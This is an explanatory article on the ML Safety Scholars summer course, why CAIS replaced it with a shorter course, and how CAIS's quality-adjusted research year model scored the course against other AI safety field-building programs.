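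Students mostly did well on the final exam, which is better evidence of learning than their ratings. But there was no test at the start, so the exam can't show how much of the material they already knew. They found the programming assignments hard but overwhelmingly useful, apart from some that contained bugs. The paper summaries were even more popular. Many graduates mentioned them without prompting, and several felt less intimidated by research papers afterward. One "felt like I was roleplaying as a researcher". Woodside chose which comments to publish, so they don't show how common each opinion was, but his account of all the written answers is a good reason to keep the summaries.

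Woodside wanted facilitators for future discussion sections, and they might not have been hard to find, since hiring good TAs had been easier than he expected. Even the existing eight TAs could have covered 96 students if each had led two groups of six a week, which would have taken as much time as their office hours did. Most students attended office hours and found them useful, but some sessions were overcrowded and others nearly empty. Woodside proposed bookable slots, which might have evened out attendance.

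Woodside also wanted to do more to build a community, though he did not really regret prioritizing other things. Some students made heavy use of the coworking sessions, and several groups of students who had not known each other before worked together. One graduate was planning an ML safety reading group at their university and said it would not be happening without MLSS. More social events after the one at the start would have been easy to try, but Woodside found it very hard to build a community online.

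## CAIS's cost-effectiveness model and the end of the program

Woodside wrote in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that the "real test" of MLSS would come when the staff asked graduates what they were doing and how the course had helped, which they planned to do in spring 2023. CAIS does not appear to have published any results, and there seems to be no public record of the graduates' careers. Compiling one would not be very hard, because Woodside published a list of the graduates and their final projects.

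On 1 May 2023, a commenter on *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* asked whether MLSS was running that year, and Woodside answered that it was not. In July, CAIS staff wrote in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* that Intro to ML Safety had replaced it.

### The replacement

The Center for AI Safety started Intro to ML Safety, a shorter course than MLSS, on 26 September 2022. The course was already in its sixth week when Woodside published his recommendations for the next MLSS. The table compares MLSS with two rounds of the new course.

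| | MLSS, summer 2022 | Intro, autumn 2022 | Intro, summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks (9 planned) | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Advertised hours a week | 30–40 | At least 5 | 5–10 |
| Required background | Programming, differential calculus, and linear algebra or statistics | Deep learning, multivariable calculus, and linear algebra or statistics | Deep learning |
| Stipend | $4,500, or $4,000 without the final project | $1,000, only for people eligible to work in the US | $500 for eligible students |

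One full MLSS stipend would have paid nine students in the summer 2023 round of Intro. CAIS recommended that applicants who lacked the background work through much the same MIT and Michigan lectures that MLSS had used. Unlike MLSS, Intro had facilitators, whom CAIS offered about $30 an hour to lead the weekly discussions.

CAIS staff expected the new course to be more cost-effective than MLSS, though they did not publish an estimate for it. They gave no other reason for the change. Lost funding may have contributed, since the FTX Future Fund had paid for MLSS and FTX went bankrupt that November. Oliver Z, an MLSS organizer, wrote that the collapse had ended the funding for a competition. CAIS published its cost-effectiveness figures two months after Woodside said MLSS would not run, so they may not have influenced the decision, although CAIS could have had early results by then.

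CAIS's more recent teaching is for a different audience. Edson's *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* invited political scientists and international relations specialists to join AI Safety, Ethics, and Society, an online CAIS course of about five hours a week. That round ended on 1 February 2026. A notice the following month advertised CAIS's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026), which funds three months of research by scholars in economics, law and related fields.

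### How the model counts research

CAIS commissioned its cost-effectiveness models to help it choose between field-building programs. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of research, or 2,000 hours, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. The scientist works today, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which concerns hostile inputs.

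CAIS's model weighted research by who did it and by topic. It valued an hour of a professor's work at ten times an hour of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's work at a tenth of a scientist's. CAIS called this weight "scientist-equivalence". Research on trojans (hidden behaviors) counted ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and some machine learning research counted for nothing.

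For each participant, the calculation is:

*QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × the total over 60 years of (research time × relevance of the topic × productivity × time discount × probability of still working in AI)*

The modelers did this twice, with and without the program, and took the difference as the benefit. They divided that by the program's cost in millions of dollars to get its cost-effectiveness.

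CAIS's example is a $200,000 program for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would work for 58 years, from graduation in year 2 to retirement in year 60. The program would lead them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something with no relevance to safety. The example assumes no discount and that nobody leaves the field. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the program produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

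### From 64 QARYs to 6.4

CAIS built its estimates in four stages, replacing the simple assumptions in this example with more realistic ones. It compared MLSS with three other programs: the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day program with scholarships for high school students; a student group, which was a composite of expensive, intensive AI safety groups at top universities; and stipends for undergraduates to do ML safety research.

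| | MLSS | Atlas | Student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $330,000 | $9,000,000 | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| QARYs after stage 1: cost and number of participants | 64 | 130 | 180 | 28 |
| Stage 2: career prospects | 90 | 350 | 170 | 130 |
| Stage 3: ability and relevance | 340 | 3,100 | 980 | 900 |
| Stage 4: productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 6.4 | 43 | 50 | 17 |
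| Final QARYs per $1 million | 19 | 4.7 | 140 | 340 |

In the first stage, every participant is still worth 1.16 QARYs, so 64 QARYs implies about 55 participants, at a cost of $6,000 each. The same arithmetic gives roughly $80,000 per participant for Atlas, $2,300 for the student group and $2,100 for the stipends. Only $4,800 of the MLSS budget was fixed, and the rest was for costs that rise with the number of students.

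The real course had 104 starters and 63 graduates. CAIS modeled each program as if it had not yet happened, which may explain why its model used a lower number, 55. The $330,000 budget looks realistic, since stipends for 63 graduates would have cost between $252,000 and $283,500. If that budget had covered all 104 starters, and they were like the modeled 55, the final figure would rise from 19 to about 36 per $1 million, which is still far below the student group's figure.

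The second stage adds the probability of each step between a summer course and a research career. A student has to pursue ML safety seriously, for example by getting a relevant internship, and may then get into a top PhD program. They then need a job at a strong research institution, with or without the PhD. These probabilities and the weights for different jobs raised the MLSS figure to 90.

In the third stage, CAIS rated the average MLSS participant's research ability at about 0.9 times the average in the machine learning field, slightly lower than for the other programs. It then estimated which topics participants would work on with and without the course. The topics affected the result more than ability did, and the MLSS figure rose to 340.

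The last stage reduced the estimate to 6.4 QARYs because most of the research would happen years later. That is about 0.12 QARYs for each of the 55 participants, equivalent to 230 hours of research by an average scientist today, which is less time than many graduates spent on the course.

### Why MLSS scored low

CAIS staff wrote that no single factor explained the differences between programs, but that MLSS was hurt most by how little it changed the relevance of participants' later research. They assumed that, without either program, MLSS students would have worked on topics as relevant as those of student group members, but that MLSS students would change direction less after taking part.

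The stages only partly support this explanation. The stipends were about 18 times as cost-effective as MLSS. Their lower cost per participant accounts for a factor of about 3, better career prospects for another factor of 3.3, and ability and relevance together for a factor of less than 2. MLSS was less cost-effective than the student group mainly because it cost more per participant and its results took longer to arrive. The student group included PhD students, who were already close to doing research.

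This helps explain why CAIS preferred Intro to ML Safety. Cutting the stipend to $500 reduced the largest cost, and requiring applicants to already know deep learning probably brought in people closer to research. But the shorter course would be more cost-effective only if its effect fell by a smaller proportion than its cost.

CAIS also compared the programs with paying a researcher. It estimated that funding a PhD student for five years would produce 35 QARYs per $1 million, and that funding a research scientist for one year would produce 170. In both cases, CAIS assumed that the funding would move the person from research with no safety relevance to research on trojans.

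A commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* asked how one scientist could produce 84 QARYs in a year. The answer was that CAIS had multiplied the tenfold weight for trojans by another factor of ten, for a scientist ten times as able as average. This gives 100, and small reductions for time and productivity lower it to 84. The PhD student gets the same hundredfold boost, but the low weight for student labor removes most of it, and a student halfway through a PhD is only about half as productive as at their peak.

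The scientist is therefore a very high standard for comparison. A scientist of average ability would score about 17 per $1 million, slightly below MLSS. A funder who can reliably find and redirect exceptional scientists should probably do that instead of running a summer course, but few funders can. Another commenter looked through the public code in the Center for AI Safety's *AI safety cost-effectiveness* repository, found that every ability setting was one, and asked where the tenfold figure came from.

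### The price of waiting

CAIS treated research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today. This discount compounds, so research done eight years from now is worth about 17% as much as research done today (0.8^8 ≈ 0.17). Eight years is roughly how long an undergraduate about to start their third year would take to finish a PhD.

The Center for AI Safety justified the rate by pointing to how research fields grow. Early on, a field often grows exponentially, and one more person matters much more among 3 researchers than among 300. Its staff suggested that if work on understanding the insides of neural networks had started a year earlier, that field might now have 20% more researchers. They thought even a 30% rate was plausible, which would make research eight years away worth about 0.06 times as much as research done today.

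CAIS also acknowledged the opposite view, that the best safety research can't be done until there are more advanced models and better concepts. Someone who thought research became 20% *more* valuable each year would value a year of research today the same as about 0.23 of a year of research eight years from now. At CAIS's rate, it would take six years of research then to match one year today.

The discount greatly changes the absolute figures but barely changes how MLSS compares with the undergraduate stipends, since both fall by a factor of about 50 in the last stage. The student group's rank depends more on the discount rate, going from joint last at very low rates to first at very high ones. A high rate also favors programs for people who are already researchers. CAIS estimated 3,300 QARYs per $1 million for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and 29,000 for a social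 event there that cost $5,200. The absolute figures should not be taken literally, since it is hard to believe that the social event was about 1,500 times as cost-effective as MLSS.

CAIS noted in 2023 that shorter forecasts for advanced AI strengthen the case for a high rate. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who took MLSS before their third year of university would finish a PhD around 2030.

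The discount also makes it easy to misread comparisons with other programs. Holton, one of the evaluators of AI Safety Camp, quickly estimated that the camp produced 333 QARYs per $1 million. This is close to CAIS's result for undergraduate stipends, which was 340, but he thought it was similar to the result for MLSS, which was 19. He said he had not read the analysis in full. Holton had assumed that a new researcher costs $30,000 and produces ten QARYs after discounting. With a discount rate of 20% a year, even an endless career of average research on adversarial robustness, starting today, would produce no more than five QARYs.

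### How much weight the figures can bear

CAIS called the analysis "a starting point for discussion, not a final verdict". Its staff said most of the assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency and for disagreements between CAIS and outside practitioners. The Atlas organizers were too busy to help, so the modelers tried to be optimistic about programs other than their own when they were very unsure.

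Relevance is the most disputed input. The staff wrote that the results could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which research matters. Switching views would not necessarily change the ranking, because it might raise or lower every program together. But MLSS would need only a sevenfold increase to match the student group, and nobody has measured what its graduates went on to research. The modelers also tested large changes to labor costs, fixed costs, job prospects and the value of different jobs. These changed cost-effectiveness by less than about a factor of three, with one exception for the student group.

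A commenter asked which inputs came from CAIS's own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. The staff had said that the inputs came from surveys of practitioners and CAIS's expertise, and often reflected what they had learned from running the programs, but this doesn't show which MLSS inputs came from which source. The planned follow-up could have supplied some of the most important inputs, including how many graduates were doing research and on what topics.

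The model also leaves out some things that MLSS might have achieved. CAIS warned that QARYs assign no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so the model would give no value to a graduate's work in AI policy. It also ignores interactions between programs. If MLSS taught someone enough deep learning to win a research stipend later, the model might credit only the stipend. CAIS staff said that a low score did not necessarily make a program a bad part of a portfolio, and that they meant the models to support decisions, not determine them.

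### What tracking alumni can show

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports the kind of follow-up that MLSS lacked, for an online course held the same year. BlueDot staff used LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts to find out what 342 participants were doing, and sent them a survey in January 2024. They estimated that 18 had been working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 (37%) were now doing so roughly full-time.

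Many of the 105 additional people had been heading for the field anyway. BlueDot checked their applications and found that only 20, about 6% of all participants, had planned a different career or had no career plans. It believed that most of those 20 would not otherwise have been working in AI safety. The 6% probably misses some people whom the course helped to carry out an existing plan, but it is much closer to the course's counterfactual effect than the 37%.

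Even this method relies on guessing what people would have done otherwise. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programs, including BlueDot's, and found that none had published a comparison group. It recommends comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, since the two groups should be similar in ability and motivation. Programs could compare how many in each group worked full-time on AI safety 18 months later, which is often visible online. They would need either applicants' consent or a documented legal justification to use application scores this way.

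MLSS turned away roughly 350 applicants, so CAIS probably has the records for such a comparison. It would have to include everyone admitted, not just the graduates. Otherwise it would compare people who finished a hard course with people who never had the chance to take it. If BlueDot's 6% held for MLSS, only about six of the 104 people who started would have changed direction because of the course, and luck could easily hide or exaggerate an effect of that size. Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programs for this reason.

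She also points out that 30% of alumni of MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. Most MLSS graduates said they would not have taken part unpaid, a mildly encouraging sign that the course had a counterfactual effect, though some might still have reached AI safety by another route.

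An 18-month follow-up would have been too early for many MLSS students. Half of the graduates were in their first or second year of university in autumn 2022, and most of those would still have been studying in early 2024. Even those who started four-year degrees in autumn 2022 should have finished by the end of 2026, so looking up the graduates' careers now would reveal much more than the survey Woodside planned for spring 2023.
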